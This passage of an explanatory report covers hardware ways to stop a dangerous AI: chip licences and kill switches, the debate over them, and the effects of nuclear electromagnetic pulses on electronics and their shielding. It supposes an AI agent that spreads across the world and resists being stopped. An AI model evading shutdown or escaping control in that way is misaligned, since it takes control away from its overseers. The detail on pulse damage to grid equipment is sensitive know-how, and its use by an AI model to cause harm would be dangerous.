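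Two other bills deal with exports. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip sales, and the Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put all three bills in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

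Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further in 2027 by proposing licences for operating advanced processors. Each processor would verify its licence before connecting. This would be much closer to the CNAS licence, though its effect on a running AI would depend on how often the processor had to check its licence.

### Nvidia's objection and the replies

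Nvidia objected to kill switches in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He argued that they create single points of failure that hostile actors could exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, but called a switch wired into a chip "a permanent flaw beyond user control". He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

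Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that checking a chip's location is very different from reading its owner's data. The Center for AI Safety says location reports would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CNAS similarly argues that licences need neither secret monitoring nor a back door. A later CNAS publication (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a built-in control that protects the owner.

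These replies address the objection about spying better than the one about outside control. A licence can leave the owner's data private, but it still lets an outsider stop the chip, and the owner cannot opt out. Supporters of licences have to show that the danger justifies this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents licences as an option for the future if the risks of AI warrant them, or for dealing with less trusted actors.

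Nvidia's products partly follow Reber's distinction. The operator controls Sentry, and Fleet Intelligence cannot turn a chip off. But foreign neoclouds must now use Fleet Intelligence, so Nvidia accepts some oversight that the user has not chosen.

### Old chips, stolen keys and shared machines

A licence has no effect on chips that lack one. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security, and chips with that security would then have to replace the old ones. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a licence, unlicensed chips would still provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. Software updates could add licences to some older chips if the chips' owners installed the updates.

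Owners may also tamper with the chips. CNAS warns that commercial security features typically cannot withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It suggests starting with chips that show visible signs of tampering, combined with inspections, and working towards chips that resist tampering altogether. More secure designs would spread thousands of small checking circuits across each chip, so that its protection doesn't depend on any single one. An owner who wants to stop a misbehaving AI has little reason to tamper, but can also just cut the power. The licence is most useful when the owner refuses to cut the power, which is also when tampering is most likely.

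The issuer's private key needs even more protection than the chips. A thief could use it to sign permits for any chip that accepts the key, and the issuer could not stop those chips by refusing permits until they received a new key. Stealing a chip's own secret key does less harm, but it could let someone fake that chip's reports. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the chip's key the main security issue for location checks.

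A legitimate issuer could also misuse its power, for instance by refusing permits to a competitor or to a country in a trade dispute. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. Countries with such worries may prefer chips that don't need a foreign licence, which would leave more chips outside the system. Dividing the signing power could reduce the risk of misuse. If each permit needed signatures from any three of five independent bodies, no single body could stop a chip or keep it running. However, stopping a chip would take three refusals, and the bodies might not agree quickly enough in an emergency.

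Like other hardware cutoffs, refusing a chip a new permit also stops everyone else's work on it. The issuer could give the operator a few hours to move other users to different chips before the current permit expires, but a dangerous agent could also keep running during those hours.

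## What a nuclear pulse does: the high-altitude tests of 1962

Cutting power, revoking credentials and refusing permits all require someone to find the right equipment first. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere can disrupt electronics that nobody has located, because it sends an electromagnetic pulse to every place on the ground within its line of sight. This high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would reach an AI's servers, the network and the machines the AI controls within a few thousandths of a second, and whoever set off the explosion could not choose which of them the pulse hit.

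Nearly all the direct evidence comes from 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a few nuclear weapons at high altitude. One American test put out street lights in Hawaii. One Soviet test disabled a telephone line in Kazakhstan and, according to less reliable accounts, a power cable and a power station.

### How gamma rays become a radio wave

Equipment failed unexpectedly during nuclear tests in the early 1950s, and later analysis traced the failures to the pulse, according to *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*. High-altitude explosions then produced much stronger signals than physicists had expected. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010) write in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that an adequate theory came only after testing had moved underground.

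A nuclear weapon typically releases about 0.1% of its energy as gamma rays, which resemble X-rays but carry more energy. Almost nothing stops them in space, but those that head down into the atmosphere knock electrons out of air molecules, mostly between 20 and 40 kilometres up. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths. Because the gamma rays arrive in a thin shell, the electrons turn nearly in step and form a sideways electric current, which radiates a radio wave much as a transmitting antenna does. The wave travels down at the same speed as the gamma rays, so each layer of air adds to it. No blast or nuclear radiation reaches the ground.

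The process also limits itself, because the freed electrons make the air conduct electricity, and the air then absorbs part of the wave. A bomb with ten times the yield therefore doesn't produce ten times the field, and Savage and colleagues find that yield is a poor guide to the strongest field on the ground.

The height of a nuclear explosion determines the area its pulse reaches. An explosion 100 kilometres up exposes everything within about 1,100 kilometres of the point below it, but the field varies in strength across that area. Savage and colleagues calculated that for a burst 75 kilometres above the central United States, the average field over the exposed area would be only about a tenth of the maximum.

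### E1, E2 and E3

Engineers divide the pulse into three parts with different causes.

| Part | When it occurs | Cause | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | The first microsecond (millionth of a second) | Electrons turning in the Earth's magnetic field | Electronics, through wires of almost any length |
| E2 | From then until about a second | Scattered gamma rays, and neutrons striking the air | Longer cables and overhead lines |
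| E3 | From about a second to several minutes | Hot debris and air disturbing the Earth's magnetic field | Power lines, telephone lines and pipelines many kilometres long |

E2 is much weaker than E1 and resembles the pulse from nearby lightning, so ordinary lightning protection helps against it unless E1 has already damaged that protection.

Like a solar storm, E3 slowly changes the magnetic field at the ground, which drives a current through long conductors, even buried ones. MRC, a US government contractor, had only limited success with simple models of the underlying currents because the patterns were so complex.

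### What a wire picks up

Engineers design and test equipment against a standard E1 pulse published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. With *t* in nanoseconds (billionths of a second), its electric field in volts per metre is

E = 65,000 × (e^(−0.04*t*) − e^(−0.6*t*)).

The field rises as the second term quickly fades, then falls as the first fades more slowly. It takes about 2.5 nanoseconds to climb from 10% to 90% of its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, and it stays above half the peak for 23 nanoseconds. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, gives the same maximum and rise time in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*. The waveform is meant as a worst case, so most places under a real burst would receive a weaker field.

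A field of 50,000 volts per metre across one centimetre of wire produces

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 volts.

The pulse produces 5,000 volts across ten centimetres, while many chips run on only a few volts. The result may be permanent damage or upset, a temporary malfunction that a reset fixes.

This multiplication stops working for long wires. The pulse travels at the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so a pulse lasting 23 nanoseconds is only about 7 metres long. A 100-metre wire is therefore never entirely inside it and does not reach 5 million volts. The pulse still drives a surge along the wire as it passes, and the surge grows if the two travel in nearly the same direction. Savage and colleagues calculated peak currents of up to hundreds of amperes in a 100-metre wire five metres above the ground. Long cables therefore collect far more energy than the wiring inside a device,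 and they can carry it indoors to a controller.

Length matters even more for E3. *Soviet Test 184*, a review of the Kazakhstan tests by the engineer Emanuelson, reports that E3 and severe solar storms generally produce 5 to 30 volts per mile, or about 3 to 19 volts per kilometre. That is less than two thousandths of a volt across a ten-centimetre circuit, but roughly 300 to 1,900 volts along a 100-kilometre power line, enough to push current through transformers designed only for alternating current.

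E1 carries little energy. At its strongest point, the standard pulse delivers 0.115 joules per square metre, about as much as a 10-kilowatt FM radio station delivers in three minutes at a distance of one mile. E1 does its damage partly because the energy arrives so fast. The pulse can also start an arc, which the equipment's own power supply may then feed until something burns out.

### Starfish Prime and the street lights of Honolulu

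At about 11 p.m. Hawaiian time on 8 July 1962, the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, about 1,445 kilometres from Honolulu. Crawford (2021) puts the yield of this test, Starfish Prime, at about 1.5 megatons, while other accounts give 1.4. The flash lit up the sky over Hawaii. People on two streets on Oahu called the police to report that their street lights had gone out at the same instant.

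In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (1989), Vittitoe, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, examined the evidence. About 30 strings of streetlights had failed, or 1% of the lights then in use, while a severe storm typically put out about four strings.

The part that failed was a safety device smaller than an American quarter. Each affected loop had about 20 lamps in series and a transformer designed to keep the current constant. If a wire broke, the voltage would rise until a spark jumped between two lead disks in the device and melted some of the lead, giving the current a path around the loop. The pulse set off the spark in loops whose wires were intact, so the current bypassed the lamps and they went dark.

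Vittitoe worked from an estimated peak field of 5,600 volts per metre at Honolulu, thought to be accurate within a factor of two. The pulse took about 38 nanoseconds to rise, but its reflection from the ground reached the wires after 9.5 nanoseconds and began to cancel it, so the effective field was about 1,300 volts per metre. On Ferdinand Street, the only damaged circuit for which he had a layout plan, the wires pointed almost towards the explosion, so the voltage built up along them. He estimated that about 950 volts reached the safety device, which was designed to spark at 1,000 to 1,200 volts.

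A voltage so close to the limit would explain why some strings failed and most did not. The lighting circuit's own voltage could also add to or subtract from the pulse, depending on when the pulse arrived. Vittitoe concluded that the pulse had caused the failures, but acknowledged that he could not do a rigorous analysis because details of the 1962 wiring were missing.

The pulse supplied very little of the energy that melted the lead. Vittitoe estimated that it delivered less than a ten-thousandth of a joule to the gap, after which the street-light transformer supplied about 33 joules per second.

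Vittitoe also considered, but rejected, the idea that the flash had triggered the photocells that switched the lights off at dawn. He rejected it because the photocells had built-in delays of seconds to minutes, which kept headlights and lightning from triggering them, and because an electrical engineer watching from a hillside saw no lights go out.

No bulbs failed, and the power grid kept running. Workers could repair a loop in about five minutes by filing the lead disks smooth and putting them back. Surviving records list 23 repairs, but the foreman later recalled many more and said his crews had skimped on paperwork that day.

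The 1% figure may understate how vulnerable this type of circuit was, because many of Honolulu's lights did not use it. Vittitoe speculated that if only a tenth of the loops with the device were running at the highest permitted voltage, the failures would be about 15% of the circuits at risk. He had no records to check that assumption against.

Many accounts also say that burglar alarms went off and that a telephone link between the islands failed. Vittitoe's study covers neither, and other accounts say Hawaii's telephone service worked normally, so any telephone failure was probably local. Vittitoe mentions trouble in the input circuits of radio receivers, and surge protectors that were triggered aboard an aircraft trailing a long antenna. Seven satellites also failed, according to heise's *How the USA destroyed its Telstar 1 satellite in a nuclear test*. Radiation in space caused those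 failures, and it is a separate hazard from the pulse that reaches the ground.

### Test 184 over Kazakhstan

On 22 October 1962 the Soviet Union exploded a 300-kiloton weapon 290 kilometres above central Kazakhstan. Unlike the Pacific, the region had industry, railways and long overland lines. Soviet engineers had instruments in place and monitored some of the telephone lines.

The best evidence comes from a 570-kilometre overhead telephone line, which Russian engineers described in a 1998 journal article. Amplifier stations divided the line into sections 40 to 80 kilometres long. The sections had gas-filled surge protectors and one-ampere fuses, and during the test every protector fired and every fuse blew.

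Russian scientists said at meetings in the United States that E1 had driven 1,500 to 3,400 amperes through the line. The figure is partly inferred from the state of the surge protectors, and the journal article doesn't include it. Emanuelson argues that this current did not blow the fuses, which could withstand very short surges of up to 3,600 amperes. He attributes the damage to E3, which drove only about 4 amperes but lasted much longer.

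The explanation makes sense because the heat released in a fuse is proportional to the square of the current multiplied by the time. If the E1 surge was 3,000 amperes for a microsecond, the product is

3,000² × 0.000001 = 9,

while 4 amperes for ten seconds gives

4² × 10 = 160,

about 18 times as much. A fuse loses some heat in ten seconds, but four times its rated current is still enough to melt it. The line may therefore have survived the fastest part of the pulse and failed several seconds later.

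The evidence for the power cable is weaker. Reports describe a shielded cable buried 90 centimetres underground, running about 1,000 kilometres from what is now Astana towards Almaty. Emanuelson accepts that the test disabled it, but thinks a single alternating-current line could not be that long without stations along the way. The cable's depth would have given little protection from E3, which peaked 20 seconds after the explosion and faded over the next minute or so.

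A power station in Karaganda that was connected to the cable caught fire. Several sources mention the fire, but almost no details are public. Emanuelson could trace the claim that the fire destroyed the station only to one sentence in the notes of a 1995 meeting between Russian and American scientists. He could not establish whether the city had other power stations.

Russian scientists also reported damage to radios about 600 kilometres away and a radar about 1,000 kilometres away. Some military diesel generators failed too, often some time after the Soviet tests. The pulse had punctured weak spots in the insulation of their windings, and the generators' own voltage then burned through it. A data centre that lost grid power would also depend on generators, and these could be damaged even if they started successfully just after a pulse.

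Russia has released only a small part of its data, and none from the area where the field was probably strongest. Most of the published cases are of equipment that failed. Without a count of the equipment that kept working, nobody outside the Russian archives can calculate what share failed, the way Vittitoe could for the lights.

### Old tests and present equipment

Much electronic equipment in 1962 used vacuum tubes, and the relays that protected Hawaii's grid were bulky electromechanical devices. Modern chips have tiny parts and work at a few volts, and an E1 pulse lasts for many of their clock cycles. Savage and colleagues conclude that E1 is likely to be a bigger problem now than it was then. Programmable logic controllers first appeared at the end of the 1960s, so neither test exposed a machine with the kind of controller that an AI would direct today.

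Sceptics can point out that a weapon of more than a megaton left 99% of Oahu's street lights on. Honolulu's field was only about a ninth of the standard maximum, but that maximum applies to one small area. If a standard pulse averages a tenth of its peak over the region it reaches, as in the burst that Savage and colleagues modelled, the average is about 5,200 volts per metre, close to what Honolulu received. Honolulu was luckier in that its pulse rose slowly. Vittitoe calculated that a rise of less than 9 nanoseconds would have put more than four times the voltage on the Ferdinand Street wires, which would probably have darkened many more street-light loops.

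Long telephone lines have become less exposed to a pulse since 1962 because glass fibre has replaced much of their copper, and a fibre cable with no metal in it picks up no current. But the amplifiers along the route still need electricity, and their power lines can carry the pulse in.

Solar storms offer more recent evidence about E3. In March 1989, a storm that changed the Earth's magnetic field by 480 nanoteslas a minute shut down Quebec's grid in 92 seconds. Emanuelson gives a figure of 1,300 nanoteslas a minute for Test 184 near Karaganda. Hawaii's power lines were too short to show a similar effect, so the survival of its grid is weak evidence of how a continental grid would fare.

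EPRI modelled E3 on the present American grid and found that voltage could collapse across several states or more, but not across the whole country in any of its scenarios. Emanuelson cites much worse estimates, in which a disturbance of 4,800 nanoteslas a minute damages about 365 large transformers and leaves 40% of Americans without power for as long as 4 to 10 years. Practical Engineering's *How Would a Nuclear EMP Affect the Power Grid?* (2022) notes that some critics consider EPRI's work optimistic. EDTF (2019), a US defence task force, objects that EPRI placed its explosions where they would not produce the strongest fields and wrongly implied that serious effects require a megaton weapon.

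The objection about yield is sound for E1, which depends little on the size of the bomb. It is weaker for E3, since Emanuelson estimates that the Starfish warhead would have raised the magnetic disturbance near Karaganda from 1,300 to more than 5,000 nanoteslas per minute.

FERC, the US energy regulator, lists substation communications among the parts of the grid most vulnerable to HEMP. Savage and colleagues take the danger seriously, but they reject the idea that every electronic device in the country would fail, and doubt that more than a very small fraction of vehicles would suddenly stop.

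Another high-altitude nuclear test could settle some of these disagreements, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space. No country has carried out a high-altitude test since 1962, so engineers have to test modern controllers with artificial pulses in a laboratory.

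## Digital and analog controls under a pulse: what the tests found

Engineers have exposed industrial controllers, computers, cars and the relays that protect power grids to artificial electromagnetic pulses. Much of this equipment malfunctioned and some burned out, often because a cable carried the surge inside. Analog chips burn out much as digital ones do, which contradicts the common belief that analog electronics would survive a pulse that destroys digital electronics. Vacuum tubes, heavy relays, motors and hydraulic machinery withstand far more.

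### How a pulse changes a stored number

Upset, a malfunction that a reset can fix, starts with a misread voltage. A digital chip reads low voltages as 0 and higher voltages as 1. In a common type that runs on 3.3 volts, an input counts as 0 below 0.8 volts and as 1 above 2 volts. If a wire is at 0.6 volts and a pulse briefly adds 1.5 volts, the chip reads a 1 instead of a 0. If the chip stores the value at that moment, the error remains after the pulse ends.

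Suppose a controller has stored a pump speed of 60%, which is 111100 in binary, or 32 + 16 + 8 + 4. If the pulse changes the first digit to 0, the stored speed becomes 28%. A check that rejects values above 100% would accept this value, and a watchdog timer would not react because the controller is still sending messages on time. A changed digit in the program itself is more likely to crash the controller. The watchdog can then restart it if the timer still works and the stored program is intact.

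A pulse can also cause latch-up, in which a chip starts to conduct between its supply and ground along an unintended path. The current continues until someone switches off the power, and may overheat and destroy the chip before then.

A pulse can make electronics malfunction ("upset") at much lower levels than it takes to damage them, according to Mindel's *DNA EMP Awareness Course Notes* (1977), a training text for the US Defense Nuclear Agency. He reports that a single pulse could impair parts of an unprotected communications centre for 20 to 40 minutes, even if no component needed replacing.

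Upset alone can have serious results. In the late 1980s, signals from a radar got into the wiring of a gas pipeline's control system near the Dutch port of Den Helder. A relay opened and closed each time the radar's beam came round, moving a large valve with it. The valve's movements sent pressure waves down the pipeline until it burst and the gas exploded, according to the EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008). The relay and valve were responding to disturbed electronics, so rugged actuators are little help if the controller that directs them is vulnerable.

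### The energy that destroys a component

Permanent damage usually comes from heat. A transistor contains junctions, thin boundaries between differently treated layers of silicon. A surge can break down a junction and concentrate the current in a small spot, which melts and leaves a short circuit. In many modern chips, a surge can also puncture an insulating layer a few billionths of a metre thick.

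For pulses between 0.1 and 10 microseconds long, Mindel relates the power *P* that destroys a junction to the length of the pulse *t* by

P = K/√*t*,

where *K* is a constant for each component. A chip that fails at 100 watts in one microsecond would need about 316 watts in a tenth of a microsecond. The energy falls from 100 microjoules (millionths of a joule) to about 32, because in a shorter pulse less of the heat has time to spread away from the junction.

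Mindel gives measurements for 15 integrated circuits (chips that combine many components), each exposed to a one-microsecond pulse. Most failed at tens or hundreds of watts. Their input and output leads were more easily damaged than the positive battery lead, probably because a surge arriving through the battery lead divides among several junctions. Long cables also tend to connect to the inputs and outputs.

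| Component | Energy that can damage it, in microjoules |
|---|---|
| Microwave diode | About 0.1 |
| Integrated circuit, one-microsecond pulse | Roughly 10 to 1,000 |
| Audio transistor | About 50,000 |
| Low-current relay or sensitive meter | About the same as an audio transistor |
| Vacuum tube | About 1,000,000 |

The figures for the other components are typical values from American simulator tests before 1977 and span a factor of ten million. Small relays are no tougher than an audio transistor, so the relay's reputation for toughness applies to the heavy ones that switch motors and power lines.

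A surge of 1,000 volts and 10 amperes that lasts 50 billionths of a second carries

1,000 × 10 × 0.00000005 = 0.0005 joules,

or 500 microjoules. If all of it reached one component, it could destroy many of Mindel's chips, but it is only a hundredth of what the audio transistor can take and a two-thousandth of what the tube can. These old figures are a rough guide to current chips, which have much smaller parts but usually also have protective circuits at their pins.

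### Why analog electronics can fail too

One advantage of an analog circuit is that it has no program to crash, and its output depends more on the present input than on anything in memory. A pulse may drive an amplifier to the end of its range, but it usually returns to normal once the surge has passed. Some analog controllers store a running total of past errors as charge on a capacitor. A pulse can alter that charge, but the control loop gradually corrects it as new sensor readings arrive.

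None of this protects the components from burning out. Mindel's integrated circuits include both analog amplifiers and digital gates, which fail at broadly overlapping power levels. He also describes a transistor that kept working after a damaging pulse, but its gain (how much it amplifies) fell from 65 to 56. Further pulses raised and lowered the gain erratically. Such changes could cause false readings in an analog circuit designed around a particular gain, though a digital switch might tolerate them.

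Other analog parts are vulnerable. Mindel found that low-voltage tantalum capacitors could fail at energies similar to those that destroy semiconductors. Among resistors, thin metal and metal-oxide film types were the weakest and wire-wound types were the toughest.

In tests that Swiss researchers reported in 1989, fields of up to 25,000 volts per metre repeatedly burned out "important analog/digital control electronics" in an 80-ton locomotive. The EMP Commission considered older diesel-electric locomotives immune because no electronics controlled their critical functions.

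Many devices that send an analog signal are also partly digital. In the commission's tests, pressure transmitters suffered physical damage and lost the calibration data they needed to give correct readings. A purely analog gauge has no stored calibration data to lose. The wiring can also matter more than whether the signal is analog or digital, because the copper wires of a 4–20 milliampere loop can carry a surge to the controller, while a metal-free optical fibre carrying digital messages picks up none.

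Electromechanical equipment did much better. The old-fashioned protective relays the commission tested, which had no integrated circuits, survived the highest test levels. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-419A* also ranks electromechanical devices as the least susceptible and describes vacuum tubes as reasonably immune. Transistors and integrated circuits, according to the handbook, have damage thresholds of a hundredth to a thousandth of the threat from a pulse. A hydraulic cylinder has no electronics to burn out, but its control valve may depend on some.

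### The vacuum tubes in the MiG-25

In September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko defected to Japan in a MiG-25 interceptor. American specialists who examined the aircraft found vacuum tubes in much of its electronics. By then, Western designers had largely moved to transistors. A popular explanation is that Soviet designers chose tubes so that the aircraft would survive nuclear pulses.

The MiG-25's vacuum tubes would have made its electronics harder to burn out, but they do not show that the designers chose them for that reason. The aircraft first flew in 1964, when the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States in semiconductors, and powerful radar transmitters used tubes in the West too. The designers would therefore have chosen much the same equipment even if they had never considered a pulse. A Soviet design document requiring pulse resistance would be much better evidence of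 their intention.

Tubes would not necessarily have kept the aircraft working. If a power supply contains even one semiconductor rectifier, a surge can burn out the rectifier and leave every tube without power. Mindel adds that digital computers are extremely sensitive to upset whether they use tubes or transistors. The Soviet tests of 1962 reportedly damaged radios and a radar when much of this equipment still used tubes.

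### The EMP Commission's tests of industrial controllers

The US Congress set up the EMP Commission to assess the threat from an electromagnetic pulse. The commission found that few people had tested modern electronics against one, so it sponsored its own tests. It acquired four control systems of the kinds used in power stations, electricity grids, and the oil and gas supply to power plants.

Engineers placed the systems, switched on and working, in a simulator that guides a pulse past the equipment. They measured the currents that weak pulses produced in the cables, then raised the field in eight steps. After each pulse they checked what still worked.

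All four systems failed at some point, but in different ways. One port on a device could break while another suffered upset and a third kept working. At fairly low fields, part of one controller showed a switch as on when it was off, and normal temperatures and voltages as abnormal. An AI that relied on these readings could send harmful commands even if the pulse had not affected the AI itself. Someone typically had to visit the device to correct such faults, which would take a long time across a pipeline or a grid.

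The simulator was too small for the long cables of a real plant, so the commission calculated how the surge would grow with length in Ethernet cables, the copper cables used in computer networks. A 200-foot cable (61 metres) would pick up a surge about seven times as large as the 25-foot cable in the test. The commission expected surges of roughly 100 to 700 amperes on typical cables, and the failures in the simulator had occurred near the lower end of that range. The simulator's pulse also lasted longer than a real one, which would make the test harsher, so the results needed adjusting before anyone could apply them to a plant.

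In a separate set of tests, engineers injected surges directly into the cables:

| Equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical relays | No upset at the highest levels tested |
| Electronic protective relays | Toughest of the electronic devices, with upset at higher levels |
| PLCs and other industrial controllers | Upset and damage at moderate levels |
| Desktop computers and the terminals of remote control systems | Most easily upset or damaged, especially through their serial ports |

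All the electronics except the serial ports withstood the disturbances that their makers claimed they could withstand. The makers had designed the equipment for the surges of normal operation, which are weaker than those from a nuclear pulse.

The ranking is useful, but the engineers typically tested only one or two units of each type, from one or two makers. The commission was looking for the level at which failures began, so its results do not show what share of a country's controllers would fail. They also do not directly cover today's AI servers. A server's chips and network ports are similar to those of a desktop computer, but it sits in a metal rack and often behind a UPS, which may absorb part of a surge on the power line.

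### Cars, trucks and traffic lights

The commission also tested 37 cars, from model years 1986 to 2002, and 18 trucks built between 1991 and 2003. Engineers raised the field in steps to about 50,000 volts per metre, with the engines on and off.

| Result with the engine running | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Engine stopped | 3 | 3 |
| Dashboard electronics needed repair | 1 | 0 |
| Minor malfunction | 25 | 10 |
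| No effect observed | 8 | 5 |

All three cars stopped at about 30,000 volts per metre or more, and the commission expected their drivers to be able to restart them. Two of the trucks restarted immediately, and the third had to be towed to a garage. None of the vehicles showed any effect from pulses while switched off.

The effects in these tests were much milder than in films where every car dies at once, but the results probably understate what the strongest field would do. The engineers stopped testing a vehicle as soon as it showed any abnormal response, so a car whose dashboard lights blinked at a low field was never exposed to the higher fields that might have stopped its engine. The commission estimated that at least 10% of running cars would have serious problems above 25,000 volts per metre. None of the vehicles was newer than 2003, so the figures are a weak guide to cars that rely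 on computers to steer and brake.

A traffic-light controller was far more sensitive. At 1,000 to 5,000 volts per metre, it switched from green to red without showing yellow, but recovered after one cycle. At 5,000 to 10,000, the timing of the lights changed until someone reset or repaired the controller. At 10,000 to 15,000, the side streets never got a green light, or the lights flashed in every direction. The engineers never saw conflicting green lights. They tested a single controller box and replaced its damaged cards as they went.

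### Protective relays, with and without their cables

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. Modern relays are small digital computers. They protect generators, transformers and other equipment that is difficult to replace (Thotakura, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Impact Analysis of High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Coupling Effects on Power Grid Protection*).

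In 2019 EPRI published a three-year study of the American transmission system. According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI's researchers modelled the surges that relays would face. They also exposed relays to simulated pulses in a laboratory. The relays generally withstood direct exposure to the field. However, Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019) reported that surges in the connecting cables could still damage or disrupt substation electronics.

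A US defence agency's tests show the same difference in more detail. In *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP*, Rooney, Bollen and colleagues (2020) tested relays from three makers, two units of each model. In fields of 74,000 to 90,000 volts per metre, well above the standard maximum, two models showed no response and one unit of the third had a frozen display. For this test the engineers connected only the relays' battery line, not the sensor wires that run through a real substation.

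They then injected currents into the wiring at the levels US military standards prescribe, which run to thousands of amperes. All three unprotected models suffered damage or faults that did not clear by themselves. The team also tested part of a power plant's control system. A field of about 30,000 volts per metre caused only a few seconds of false temperature readings, but the system was susceptible to injected currents of a tenth to a third of the military levels.

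The engineers fitted the equipment rack's wire entry points with inexpensive spark gaps and varistors, which divert high voltages to ground. Two relay models then survived the maximum test current without upset or damage. The third still failed, but only at more than five times the level that had damaged it before. Rooney and colleagues recommend this protection for substations and power plants, although it falls short of the full military standard.

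In another experiment, the team checked whether a pulse too weak to damage a relay could make it open a breaker by mistake. They set the relay to trip at 9.2 amperes and injected 25 amperes. The relay did not respond to a pulse of 4.1 milliseconds but did respond to one of 4.5 milliseconds. E1, the fast part of a nuclear pulse, lasts about a microsecond, so the relay's filters should block it, though slower parts of the nuclear pulse may still get through.

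### How much would fail

The EMP Commission concluded that a pulse would affect a significant fraction of remote control systems and that the grid in the main area of attack would almost certainly collapse. EPRI's research found only regional collapses and did not support predictions of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. Randy Horton, who managed the research, told Utility Dive that it did not support the claim that nine out of ten Americans would die.

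The dispute is partly about how much voltage relays can withstand. According to EDTF, the defence task force that criticised EPRI's report, the commission's relays suffered upset or damage at 3,000 to 5,000 injected volts, whereas EPRI's malfunctioned at 15,000 to 80,000. EDTF members praised EPRI's relay tests but warned, in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), that a government relying on EPRI's report would fail to protect the grid effectively.

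The two sets of tests were done more than a decade apart, and newer relays may be tougher. The test equipment may also explain some of the disagreement. Rooney and colleagues point out that their generators delivered less current into the controllers than into a short circuit, so the generator's setting alone isn't enough to determine the stress on a device. Testing the same relays on the same generator would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

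Assumptions about the field matter even more, since most exposed places would receive less than the standard peak of 50,000 volts per metre. By the commission's rough rule, doubling the peak field increases the damage about tenfold. If 10% of controllers failed at 20,000 volts per metre, the rule would predict 1% at 10,000 and 0.1% at 5,000. Estimates of the number of broken controllers could therefore differ a hundredfold between two studies that used the same test results but assumed different fields.

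Cable length has a similar effect. The commission calculated that the long, exposed cables in a substation could often pick up more than 20,000 volts. That is several times the voltage that disabled the relays it tested, and enough to disable the weakest of those EPRI tested. A relay with short or shielded cables might receive a small fraction of that voltage.

Whether the equipment is switched on also matters, although the commission's vehicle tests are the only clear comparison for electronics. Its tests of power-line insulators also suggest this. Earlier studies had rated the insulators as hardly vulnerable, but when engineers left the power on, the pulse started an arc and the line's own current destroyed some of them.

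The two sides also disagree about what a given number of failures would do to the grid. The commission thought that a sudden loss of 1% of electricity demand could cause a collapse, and that a loss of more than 10% very likely would. In July 2026 the grid around Virginia lost nearly 4% of its demand and did not collapse. But the computers and relays that operators need to rebalance the grid were working then, and a pulse could disable them too.

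Idaho National Laboratory found many earlier sources on the subject inadequate because their tests were old. A newer paper from Sandia National Laboratories, *HEMP Testing of Substation Yard Circuit Breaker Control and Protective Relay Circuits*, describes a method for testing relays and breaker controls as a circuit, based on the surges that a pulse produces in the substation's cables. Sandia developed the method with the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories.

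## Pulses as a way to stop an AI, and what shielding changes

In most of these tests, the controllers and relays were exposed to the pulse without a building around them. An AI's servers are usually indoors, where ordinary metal walls can weaken the field by a factor of 10 and purpose-built steel walls by a factor of 10,000, which makes it harder to stop an AI with a pulse. Microwave weapons, which aim a pulse at chosen targets, have brought down dozens of drones at once. But using pulses to stop an AI that has spread around the world would take scores of nuclear explosions and could still fail.

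### From 50,000 volts per metre to five

Engineers measure shielding effectiveness in decibels. If *E* is the field outside and *S* is the shielding in decibels, the field inside is

E × 10^(−*S*/20),

so every 20 decibels divides the field by ten. CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) gives rules of thumb for ordinary buildings. The table applies them to the standard peak of 50,000 volts per metre. The last row is the level that the US military standard for critical ground facilities generally requires.

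| Enclosure | Shielding, in decibels | Field inside, in volts per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 | 50,000 |
| Masonry | 5 | 28,000 |
| Concrete, no windows | 10 | 16,000 |
| Metal siding, no windows | 20 | 5,000 |
| All metal, no windows | 30 | 1,600 |
| Military standard | 80 | 5 |

At 5 volts per metre, one centimetre of wire picks up a twentieth of a volt, compared with 500 volts in the open. A twentieth of a volt would not disturb most digital chips. Layers of shielding add up, so a steel cabinet with 30 decibels of shielding inside a hall with 20 gives 50 decibels and a field of about 160 volts per metre, as long as neither has gaps.

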